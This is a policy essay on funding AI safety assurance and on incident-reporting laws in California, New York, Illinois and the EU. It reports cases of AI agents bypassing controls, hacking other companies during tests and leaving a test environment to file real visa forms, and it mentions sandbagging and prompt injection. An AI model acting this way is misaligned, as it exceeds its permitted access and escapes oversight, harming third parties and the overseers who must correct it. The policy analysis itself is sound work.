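# How to sustain funding for AI safety assurance and public attention to AI risks

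## What AI assurance is and why too little of it is paid for

AI assurance is the work of producing evidence that an AI system is safe and does what its maker says it does. People do this by testing systems, auditing the companies behind them, and certifying that a system or company meets published requirements. Developers do some of this work, and specialist firms, researchers and government institutes do the rest. All of them need money for skilled staff and computing power, and access to systems that companies would often rather keep closed.

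A market for AI assurance already exists. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimated that the British assurance industry added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. But independent firms made up a relatively small part of that, and the government could not say how good the services were. It also described the market incentives to invest in new assurance methods as weak. Whether a billion pounds is a lot depends on what assurance would earn if everyone who benefits from it paid, and most of them don't.

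### The basic terms

Suppose an online retailer lets an AI agent (a program that takes actions as well as answering questions) handle refunds. When a customer writes in, the agent reads the order history, decides whether to give a refund and, if so, sends the money. The retailer built the agent on a model from a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable AI models.

An *evaluation* is a test of what the agent can do or how it behaves. The retailer's engineers might give it ten thousand invented requests and count its wrong decisions. Some requests would be honest, some would be fraudulent, and some would contain hidden instructions to pay out ten times the price.

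In an *audit*, someone independent of the retailer examines whether its claims are true and its practices sound. If the retailer promises its bank that a human approves every refund above $500, an auditor would read the logs, interview staff and find out who can switch the limit off. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that auditors of frontier developers need non-public information because published material rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened a bad result. They also think that an audit of a firm like the retailer is fully credible only if someone has audited the AI model it uses.

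A *standard* is a published set of requirements for checking a product or an organisation, such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI. *Certification* is a statement by an independent body that the retailer meets the standard. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, writes standards but doesn't issue certificates, so the retailer would have to hire a separate certification body. *Accreditation* is official recognition that this body is competent. In Britain, the national accreditation service, UKAS, grants it and has been developing accreditation for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation is optional, and a certifier without it may still be competent, but the retailer's customers have less reason to believe that it is.

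Definitions of "audit" and "assurance" vary. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for examinations of the technology and "assurance" for work that also covers the company's processes, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" for work that covers both.

### Why the money falls short

Much of the harm from an unsafe system falls on people who neither built nor bought it. If the refund agent wrongly turns a customer down, the customer may complain and perhaps shop elsewhere, which gives the retailer a reason to fix the fault. If a fraudster talks the agent into revealing other people's bank details, those people and their banks bear much of the loss. Trout (2025) reviewed the economic literature on this difference in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. Market pressure helps make firms careful when the victims are their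 customers, but when the victims are strangers, firms have little to worry about besides lawsuits. The threat of a lawsuit is weaker when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents, arguing that firms that deploy them unverified keep the gains and spread the risk to others.

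Buyers also have trouble seeing how safe a system is. A developer knows which problems came up in training and how the model did on internal tests, but keeps much of this to itself. If one vendor of refund agents spends heavily on testing and another spends nothing, both can put the same reassuring paragraph on their websites. A retailer that cannot tell them apart will not pay extra for either, so the careful vendor bears the cost of testing without earning more. Economists call the result adverse selection, and Brundage and colleagues expect it in frontier AI unless outsiders can check what developers say.

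Safety knowledge is also a public good, because one firm's use of it leaves no less for the others and keeping the others out is hard. If the careful vendor's researchers find a reliable way to catch hidden instructions in refund requests, every competitor can use it for free once they publish it or one of them changes jobs. Trout adds that safety research costs a lot up front, and that in a crowded market each firm has fewer sales to recover that cost. A firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Even within a single company, safety research competes for computing power with capability research and paying customers, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026).

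In some of the models that Trout reviews, firms spend too much on safety because they sell near-identical products and compete for customers by making them safer. But this requires customers who can judge safety, which buyers of AI mostly can't do.

There is little direct evidence of how much AI companies underspend on safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged that studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and relied on theory and evidence from other industries. The best substitute so far is expert judgement. In *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), AI scientists from several regions called for faster investment in safety research to keep pace with commercially driven growth in capabilities. After Singapore convened the exchange again in May 2026, an updated consensus with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries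 stated that investment in capabilities was still outpacing safety efforts. The contributors noted that revenues from frontier models had grown by over 400% in a year and that AI investment in 2026 was on track to exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy.

Many of these people do safety research for a living, so it is not surprising that they call for more of it. Another of their conclusions is more telling because it does not serve their interests. They wrote that researchers had predicted some prominent incidents of the previous year and had known for years how to mitigate them, but that market incentives alone had not been enough to prevent them. They judged the science on AI-generated sexual abuse images comparatively mature, and attributed the problem to gaps in standardisation and adoption and to safeguards that users can remove. More research money would do little to make companies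 use remedies that are already known.

### When a developer pays for safety

The textbook benchmark for care, which Trout also uses, is that a firm should keep adding precautions until the last dollar spent prevents exactly a dollar of expected harm. For a single yes-or-no decision this gives a simple condition. A developer that looks only at its own money spends *c* on safety if

*a*(*p*₀ − *p*₁)*L* > *c*

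Here *p*₀ is the chance of harm without the spending, *p*₁ is the chance with it, *L* is the size of the loss, and *a* is the share of the loss that the developer bears through lawsuits, lost customers or damage to its own business. Society bears the whole loss, so its test is the same but with *a* set to 1.

In this hypothetical example, a round of testing and repairs costs $5 million and cuts the chance of a serious accident that year from 4% to 2%. The accident would cost $1 billion, of which the developer would bear 10%. The expected loss falls from $40 million to $20 million, so society gains $20 million for $5 million of spending. The developer's share of that gain is only $2 million, so it would lose $3 million by paying for the work, and its decision not to invest is financially sound.

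Every instrument for funding assurance tries to close that $3 million gap, and each works on a different part of the condition.

| Instrument | What it changes | What would tip the developer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Incident disclosure and liability | Raises *a* | Its share of the loss rises above 25% |
| Audits and certificates | Let outsiders see *p* | Buyers pay over $3 million more for the safer system |
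| Insurance | Puts a price on *p* | Its premium falls by more than $5 million |
| Subsidies, fees and public budgets | Pay *c* | Others cover more than $3 million of the cost |

Disclosure raises *a* because a developer loses no customers over an accident that stays secret, and the victims may never learn whom to sue. Liability raises *a* directly, although *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a case in which a model provider passes its liability on to downstream firms through higher fees. Standards give auditors and certifiers criteria to check against, and a purchasing rule can make a sale depend on the result.

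The incentive in the insurance row depends on how much of the loss the developer must bear. If the developer bears only 10% of a $1 billion loss, an insurer that covers all of its liability expects to save just $2 million in claims when the risk halves, so it cannot fund a $5 million discount from those savings. Insurance can turn a vague future risk into a yearly bill, but the bill will be small if the developer is legally responsible for little of the loss.

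User fees are mandatory payments that regulated companies make to fund the body that oversees them. The industry still bears the cost, but funding no longer depends on whether each company would choose to pay for testing.

### Where the condition breaks down

Nobody can measure the 4% and the 2%. In mature safety-critical industries, engineers often have to show that a system meets a numerical reliability threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, computer scientists cannot yet give that kind of assurance for AI, and test results are a poor guide to how systems behave in real use. The report cites a study of language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm, as a retailer might want a refund agent to sound. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet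 they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Models also sometimes underperform during tests, which researchers call sandbagging.

If the $5 million reduces the risk only from 4% to 3.5%, society gains $5 million and breaks even. An evaluator who cannot distinguish a remaining risk of 2% from one of 3.5% therefore cannot judge whether the spending is an excellent investment or a pointless one.

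The loss may also exceed what the company is worth. Suppose the law made the developer liable for everything, so that *a* is 100%, but the company is worth only $200 million and can lose no more than that. Cutting its risk of ruin from 4% to 2% is then worth $4 million to it. That is less than the $5 million investment, so it still does not invest. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Trout cites studies of environmental accidents that find strong evidence of this effect and suggest compulsory insurance can help.

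How far this applies to frontier AI depends on the company. Trout asked which developers could survive a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. On mid-2025 finances, which are now well out of date, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, and many of the start-ups plausibly could not. Trout nonetheless concluded, with some surprise, that developers' inability to cover such a liability was not the industry's main distortion. Trout's gut feeling was that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash against an accident. This is weak evidence, but the condition does assume that a developer calmly weighs one sum of money against another, and a founder who expects the winner of a race to take the whole market may not. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for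 Catastrophic Losses* (2024), also suggests that beyond some very high level, more liability would lead developers to do less rather than to take more care.

### Bursts and steady flows

The worked example covers one year, but the cost recurs because the retailer rewrites the agent's instructions, the developer replaces the model, and fraudsters learn new tricks. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. If the developer pays for testing only once, the risk may well return towards 4%.

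One-off funding has a fixed amount and usually an end date. In its Fairness Innovation Challenge, the UK government gave four teams a little over £500,000 to develop ways of auditing AI systems for bias. The challenge ended in March 2025, and anyone can now use the results. This is a sensible way to buy a public good, but it does not pay anyone to keep auditing. The government's £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund is far bigger, but it is also a fixed sum.

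Pledges can have the same weakness, though less obviously. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* cites OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to research on aligning superintelligent AI. The words "to date" fixed the amount, so the commitment would not grow as the company bought more chips. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety and ethical use. Under that rule, the minimum a company had to spend on safety and ethical use would rise with its AI research budget.

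An announcement and a record of payment are enough to show that a burst of funding happened. Showing that funding is sustained takes longer, because it requires evidence such as payments over several budget years (including years without a scandal), audit contracts that clients renew, or a legal duty to pay that outlasts the minister or donor who first took an interest. Similarly, a jump in news coverage after an incident shows a burst of public attention. Attention has lasted if news coverage, concern in surveys or the number of questions in parliament is still above its old level a year later, with no new incident to explain it.

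## Laws that require AI companies to report incidents

An incident occurs when an AI system causes harm or breaks the limits that people set for it. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. A law that requires developers to report both can make them bear more of the loss from an incident, and the reports also help measure risk. An insurer with several years of reports can better estimate whether the chance of an accident is 4% or 2%. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists this among the reports' uses, along with finding new risks and checking whether safeguards work.

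In the United States, the reporting duties aimed at AI developers come from state law. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no general federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not caused concrete harm, although a bill in Congress would create one. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires companies to notify people when certain personal data leaks. An agent that does something alarming in a test may trigger neither rule. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that fill part of this gap, and the European Union has its own rules.

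### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that rogue AI agents had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and broken into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. This happened during a security evaluation with insufficient safeguards, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). Developers soon identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. For example, Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

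Reporting laws did little to bring the recent AI incidents to public attention. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI, traces public knowledge of the incidents to independent researchers, AI firms, companies that AI agents had breached, and government evaluators. OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Some voluntary investigations followed and produced concrete lessons, but they were limited in scope and left important questions open.

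California's law, SB 53, had been in force since January. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it after vetoing SB 1047, a broader bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. A California State Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as much narrower than its predecessor and "very light-touch". *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, after the breach, Wiener argued that Newsom should have kept the original draft. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked the state in August to strengthen it. OpenAI may have changed its mind about the risk, or it may have seen little to lose from a rule requiring its rivals to disclose their accidents, since it had already disclosed its own.

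### What counts as reportable

All three states require developers to report a "critical safety incident". The definition in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has four categories, and California uses the same four:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this results in death or injury.
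- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

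The Hugging Face breach fits this list poorly. The harm was to computer systems, so the categories that require a death or injury don't apply, and the damage would have had to exceed $1 billion to count as a catastrophe. The remaining category is deception, but although the agents bypassed OpenAI's controls, bypassing a control doesn't always mean deceiving the people who set it. The breach also happened during an evaluation, and someone would still have had to conclude that it revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California's officials could have based their answer on any of these points, though the evaluation point is arguable because a test of hacking skill isn't obviously designed to make a model deceive its developer.

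A stranger case came to light in October 2026, when Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by models it had been testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how one model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy would not load, the model went to the State Department's real website and used the live form instead. It submitted 20 unfinished visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had stayed secure. Anthropic itself told the government what had happened. On the facts Hoefer gives, none of the four categories applies. Yet the case showed that a model could leave its test environment, and few lessons in AI safety do so little damage.

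The laws also limit who has to report. New York defines a frontier developer as one that has trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Matias and Zhang object that a threshold based on computing power cannot account for AI agents, and would rather consider a system's autonomy, where people use it and which tools it can operate. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The original developer of such a model may never learn what it did. If the online retailer ran its refund agent on its own copy of an open model, the retailer would probably be the first to notice a problem, and none of the three laws would require it to tell anyone.

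New York's Act requires all frontier developers to report incidents, but it allows fines for failing to report only against large ones, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

### Detection and deadlines

| Law | In force | Ordinary deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
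| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Mostly 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |

All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when people are in imminent danger. In California and New York, companies must send that faster report to an authority suited to the danger, such as the police. The Illinois deadlines are from the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, most of the Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, and the duties on safety frameworks and independent audits take effect later.

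When the countdown begins matters more than whether a state allows 72 hours or 15 days. Another of Anthropic's October disclosures concerned a false tip that one of its models sent to the Philadelphia Police Department in July 2026. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and notified the department in early October, and the police criticised the delay of roughly two months. Most of that time had passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. Even if the state laws had covered a false police tip, a developer could have met a 72-hour deadline that began at detection and still left the police with a false lead for roughly two months.

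California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" an incident. The New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026) is worded more tightly. Its 72-hour period begins when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't extend the deadline by delaying a formal conclusion. But the reporting section has no rule on how closely developers must monitor their agents, so companies that monitor less will have less to report.

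Outsiders and employees can fill some of this gap. California and New York must both set up a way for members of the public to report incidents, although their offices have to review only developers' reports. California also protects employees who raise the alarm. New York's Act has no equivalent, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), while the sponsor of the Illinois law lists whistleblower protection among its features. The chart also notes that California's legislators meant SB 53 to apply beyond the state's borders, whereas New York's Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A model that a Californian company uses only in its Californian offices could fall outside New York's Act.

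### After the report arrives

The report can be very short. California and New York both ask for the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies as an incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. The state office must review the report and may share it with other parts of government.

After reporting an incident, the developer mostly decides what happens next. In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, LaRoche (2026) criticises the state laws for requiring reports without specifying what investigation follows or what evidence the developer must keep. If an agent broke into another company's servers and the developer later deleted the agent's logs in a routine clean-up, the state would know from the report that the break-in happened but might never find out why.

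The public learns even less, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, according to the copy of its reporting section that Counsel Stack publishes. New York's statute similarly exempts reports from the state's freedom-of-information law, including reports that the office passes to other government bodies. Each state will instead publish anonymised and aggregated information once a year, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the state's first summary as due on 1 January 2027. New York's first is due a year later.

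There are only a few frontier developers, and critical safety incidents are supposed to be rare. Readers may learn almost nothing from a summary of one or two events that leaves out names and sensitive details. California's first summary could lawfully omit the Hugging Face breach because the state decided that the breach was not reportable.

A confidential report to a state office reaches neither customers nor victims, and neither state's reporting section requires the developer to inform the victim. This weakens the case for disclosure as a way to make developers bear more of the loss. These laws are better understood as a way to educate governments. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends SB 53 on those terms. It argues that companies hold most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own safety practices and requires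 them to disclose evidence that officials can check. It also concludes that California will have to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the three state laws and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable argument for requiring information before telling companies what to do, but it gives less support to the present reporting threshold, since a state that plans to learn from incidents needs to hear about more of them.

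One duty does produce information regularly. In New York, large developers must send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another agreed schedule. California and Illinois have similar requirements. Developers must send these summaries even when nothing has gone wrong, but the summaries contain the developer's view of its own risks.

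### The European rules

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, as an event or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Property damage can qualify even if it is far below a billion dollars.

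Providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants or scoring borrowers, must report serious incidents to national authorities. They have 15 days from becoming aware of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days if critical infrastructure is disrupted. They must also investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could spoil a later inquiry. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of the high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the core requirements until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover.

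Since August 2025, the Act has separately required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible remedies to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A developer whose agents have hacked another company therefore has a much clearer reason to report it to the EU than to California.

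OpenAI's notice to the EU suggests that the broader definition makes a difference, although this is a single case and the company might have told the authorities anyway. GovAI points out that the EU rules do not require an independent external investigation after a report, or require developers to share the lessons routinely across the industry.

### The federal guidance of October 2026

The White House took up incident reporting after Anthropic's October disclosures. Its new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents with their models and quickly repair any damage. It did not ask Emil Michael, the War Department's under secretary for research, to work out how developers should file these reports until its first formal meeting some days later. The word "must" also overstated developers' legal duty, since less than a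 month earlier Merken and Scarcella had found no general federal requirement to report.

The next day, the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) published a much more careful document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, and may also apply to companies that deploy them. The agencies use the administration's term "super intelligence", or SI, for such systems.

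In their definition, a *control incident* happens when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that undermine an explicit or implicit policy, control or security measure that its operator set up to limit the task or keep the agent under human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take those actions. An event can qualify even if nobody outside the company is harmed. A *control near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

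If a fraudster hides an instruction in a message and the retailer's refund agent pays out ten times the price, that is a security failure but not primarily a control incident, because an attacker directed the payment. If the agent can't complete a refund and, on its own initiative, uses a manager's password to raise its payment limit, that is a control incident. If it finds the password and is about to use it when a monitoring system shuts it down, that is a near miss.

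Under these definitions, the visa applications look like a control incident, as Hoefer argues, and so does the Hugging Face breach. Neither has to have caused a death, an injury or a billion dollars of damage to qualify. So developers in the United States are allowed to report far more than the very little they have to.

The agencies want developers to prepare for incidents by limiting what AI agents can reach, agreeing on how to score severity, running drills and giving outsiders a way to report problems. During an incident, developers should collect evidence, shut down the unwanted activity, and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work. The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer adds that the guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis and follow-up reports, and that it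 sets up channels for sharing information about incidents and near misses with the three agencies. Much of what LaRoche finds missing from the state laws is therefore in the federal guidance, which is voluntary.

State law offers one way to give such guidance some force. California and New York can each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for their own reporting rules, if its requirements are equivalent or stricter. A developer that chooses this route breaks state law if it fails to meet the federal standard. New York would also receive copies of the federal reports, which California's reporting section does not require. The arrangement is optional, however, and a developer is unlikely to volunteer for a wider duty than it already has.

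It is also unclear who in the supply chain should report an incident. If one company builds an agent on another's model and the agent misbehaves in a third company's systems, any of the three might assume that someone else will report it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on an event with more than 400 participants, lists clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work, along with better ways to share incident information.

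### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief came out a month before the federal guidance and addresses lawmakers in the US states and the EU. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. California and New York already ask whether an incident involved internal use, but their exception for certain evaluations leaves room for argument.
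3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable attribution, so that the victim of a rogue agent can find out whose it was. Outside researchers have identified further incidents since July that allegedly involve agents linked to OpenAI, and better attribution would help to settle such allegations.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
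6. Test safe harbours, meaning legal protections for those who report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to make plans to fix failures, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two matter most, because a rule about investigations has no effect on an event that nobody has to report. But agents do unexpected things all the time in testing, and if developers had to report every blocked attempt to open a forbidden web page, the reports would overwhelm the office that receives them. A near-miss rule needs a way to separate trivial events from alarming ones, and the federal agencies still list severity scores as an area for future work. Until there is an agreed scale, a sensible compromise would be to require prompt reports only when an agent got past at least one working control, and to collect the rest as periodic counts.

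The third recommendation would do the most to fund assurance, because a legal duty to investigate would give independent investigators paid work that did not depend on a developer's goodwill after bad publicity. Someone would still have to choose the investigators and pay them. New York already charges large developers for the cost of administering its Act, which is one possible model for funding them.

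### When candid reports become evidence

The main objection to incident-reporting laws is that the most useful reports also expose companies to the most legal risk. Hoefer notes that a candid account may explain what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. These details would help anyone trying to prevent the next incident, but they would help a plaintiff or prosecutor just as much.

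The fines in the state laws are too small to ensure that developers report incidents frankly. Suppose a frank report would add $5 million to what a developer expects to lose in court. New York can fine a large developer at most $1 million for a first failure to report, so a developer that compared only these two sums would keep quiet even if it were certain that the state would find out. Concealment also risks bad publicity and action by the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue companies that mislead consumers by hiding known dangers. But a developer could instead file on time and say as little as possible, which is harder to punish, and a form that requires a short and plain statement makes this easier.

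Current laws only partly protect developers' incident reports. The exemptions from public-records law stop a journalist or competitor from obtaining a report from the state, but they do not by themselves stop a plaintiff from asking a court to make the developer hand over its own copy. New York's Act gives victims no right to sue over a violation of the Act itself, but it leaves their other legal rights untouched. In Illinois, the developer's first account of an accident goes straight to the Attorney General, who may later take the developer to court. New York's office only has to consider passing reports to the Attorney General. If fear of legal consequences makes reports less candid, Illinois should get the most guarded ones.

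One option is for AI companies to share information about incidents with each other in confidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but details of how they use it were unclear. Confidential sharing could spread a fix quickly, but it does not help victims, insurers or regulators, and outsiders cannot tell whether any company does it.

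A safe harbour goes further by changing the legal consequences of reporting. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary version, it suggests something like a bond, which developers pay when they join and get back in stages as long as they participate in good faith. The bond is a clever addition because developers could lose money for not reporting, without a regulator having to prove that a particular report was missing. Someone would still have to judge good faith, which is difficult without access to the developer's logs.

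A safe harbour that gives too much protection weakens a developer's incentive to reduce risk. In the worked example, a developer that bears 10% of a $1 billion loss gains $2 million from halving its risk, at a cost of $5 million. If a generous safe harbour cut its share of the loss to 2%, that gain would fall to $400,000. Developers would report accidents more frankly, but there would be more accidents. A narrower rule would avoid most of this harm by keeping the report itself out of court but leaving victims free to prove the same facts from logs, emails and witnesses. This only works if the logs still exist, so a safe harbour should come with GovAI's rule on preserving data.

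OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed embarrassing incidents in 2026 without a general safe harbour, which is some evidence against the strongest form of the objection. But both had other reasons to disclose. Some of the incidents had victims who might have gone public first, and Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in the same month as its October disclosures, which may have made openness with investors more attractive. The evidence also excludes any companies that stayed silent. Matias and Zhang believe New York's Act gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports cheaper to file and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest.

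GovAI is right to suggest a pilot, because there is so little evidence from AI on whether this measure works. A state could protect reports of near misses first. Near misses harm nobody, so the protection would take little or nothing away from victims. Officials could see within a year or two whether developers sent more reports and whether the reports contained anything useful.

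## What mandatory disclosure has changed in other industries

No published study appears to have measured whether requiring developers to report AI incidents makes them spend more on safety. The state laws are too new to provide much evidence, and developers publish few comparable figures on safety spending. But governments have required other industries to disclose bad news for decades, and economists have studied the effects.

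The best studies compare companies that a new rule covers with similar companies that it doesn't, before and after the rule starts. If injuries fell by 15% in the first group and 5% in the second, the researchers would credit the rule with the extra 10 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the rule. One of the most influential findings on disclosure is in doubt because the groups it compared may not have met that condition.

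### Mine safety records in financial reports

In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a clause in the Dodd-Frank Act, that year's financial reform law, requiring public companies that own mines to list their serious safety violations in the quarterly and annual reports they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They also had to file a separate notice within four business days of receiving an imminent danger order, one of the most serious citations an inspector can issue.

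The federal mine safety agency already put this information on its website, typically within a day of an inspection. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) could therefore measure the effect of bringing public information to a bigger audience. It compared about 2,700 mines under the new rule with about 23,500 others between 2002 and 2013. Citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% at the mines under the rule, relative to the rest. In a smaller sample that left out tiny mines, there was a 13% fall in injuries that killed or permanently disabled someone or kept them off work for at least a week.

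Even if inspectors became more lenient once serious citations had to appear in financial reports, that would not explain the drop in serious injuries. Nor would it readily explain why minor citations, which companies did not have to disclose, also fell. The two groups of mines had also followed similar trends before 2010 and responded similarly to a 2006 safety law that covered both.

Coal mines under the rule also produced 7.1% less coal per hour worked, which the researchers estimate raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. This is evidence that disclosure can make companies give up money for safety, which a reporting law for AI would need to do.

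Investors' reactions may explain part of the effect. When a company filed several danger notices, its share price fell by an average of 2% after the first and about half a percent after later ones. Before the rule, when danger orders appeared only on the agency's website, share prices hardly moved. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, mutual funds also cut their holdings more than twice as much when an order appeared in an SEC filing as when it appeared only on the website.

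The evidence on share prices is weaker than the evidence on injuries, because several of the price effects only just pass a lenient statistical test. Olsen et al. (2020) were more sceptical about the mine rule, arguing in *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* that without research into the right reporting threshold, mandatory disclosures are unlikely to achieve governments' aims. Executives may also have paid more attention to safety simply because they had to sign off on the record every quarter.

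### How customers and investors react

Data breach laws are a closer match for AI incidents, since they also concern software failures that harm outsiders. By the end of 2009, 45 American states required companies to tell people when their personal data had been lost or stolen. Because the states acted in different years, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) could compare states with and without a law, using identity theft reports from all 50 states for each half-year from 2002 to 2009.

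Researchers estimated that state data breach notification laws reduced identity theft by 5.7%, with a plausible range of 1.7% to 9.8%. The 2011 journal version gives 6.1%. An earlier draft, with data only up to 2007, put the reduction at 2%, as Schneier notes in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. The researchers describe the result as a fall in identity theft caused by breaches, but their data covered all reported identity theft, including cases that began with a lost wallet. Stricter laws did not reduce identity theft more than weaker ones.

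A modest fall could have come from people protecting themselves after a warning, or from companies improving their security because they feared having to send one. Many people seem to have done little when warned. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected accepted free credit monitoring.

Customers don't seem to punish companies much either. In 2014, criminals stole 56 million card numbers from Home Depot, the largest American home improvement chain. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) examined debit card sales at 302 of its stores over the 20 weeks around the news. They reasoned that angry customers could leave most easily where the rival chain Lowe's had a store nearby, so they compared 188 stores with a Lowe's within three miles to 114 without one. They found no sign that the first group lost business.

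This evidence covers only one company, and the estimate for sales is too imprecise to rule out a relative fall of 15%. The estimate for customer visits is more precise, and makes a fall of much more than 5% unlikely. But if customers everywhere had cut back equally, the comparison would not have shown it. Also, the news came from an independent journalist, Brian Krebs, and Home Depot apparently hadn't known about the breach.

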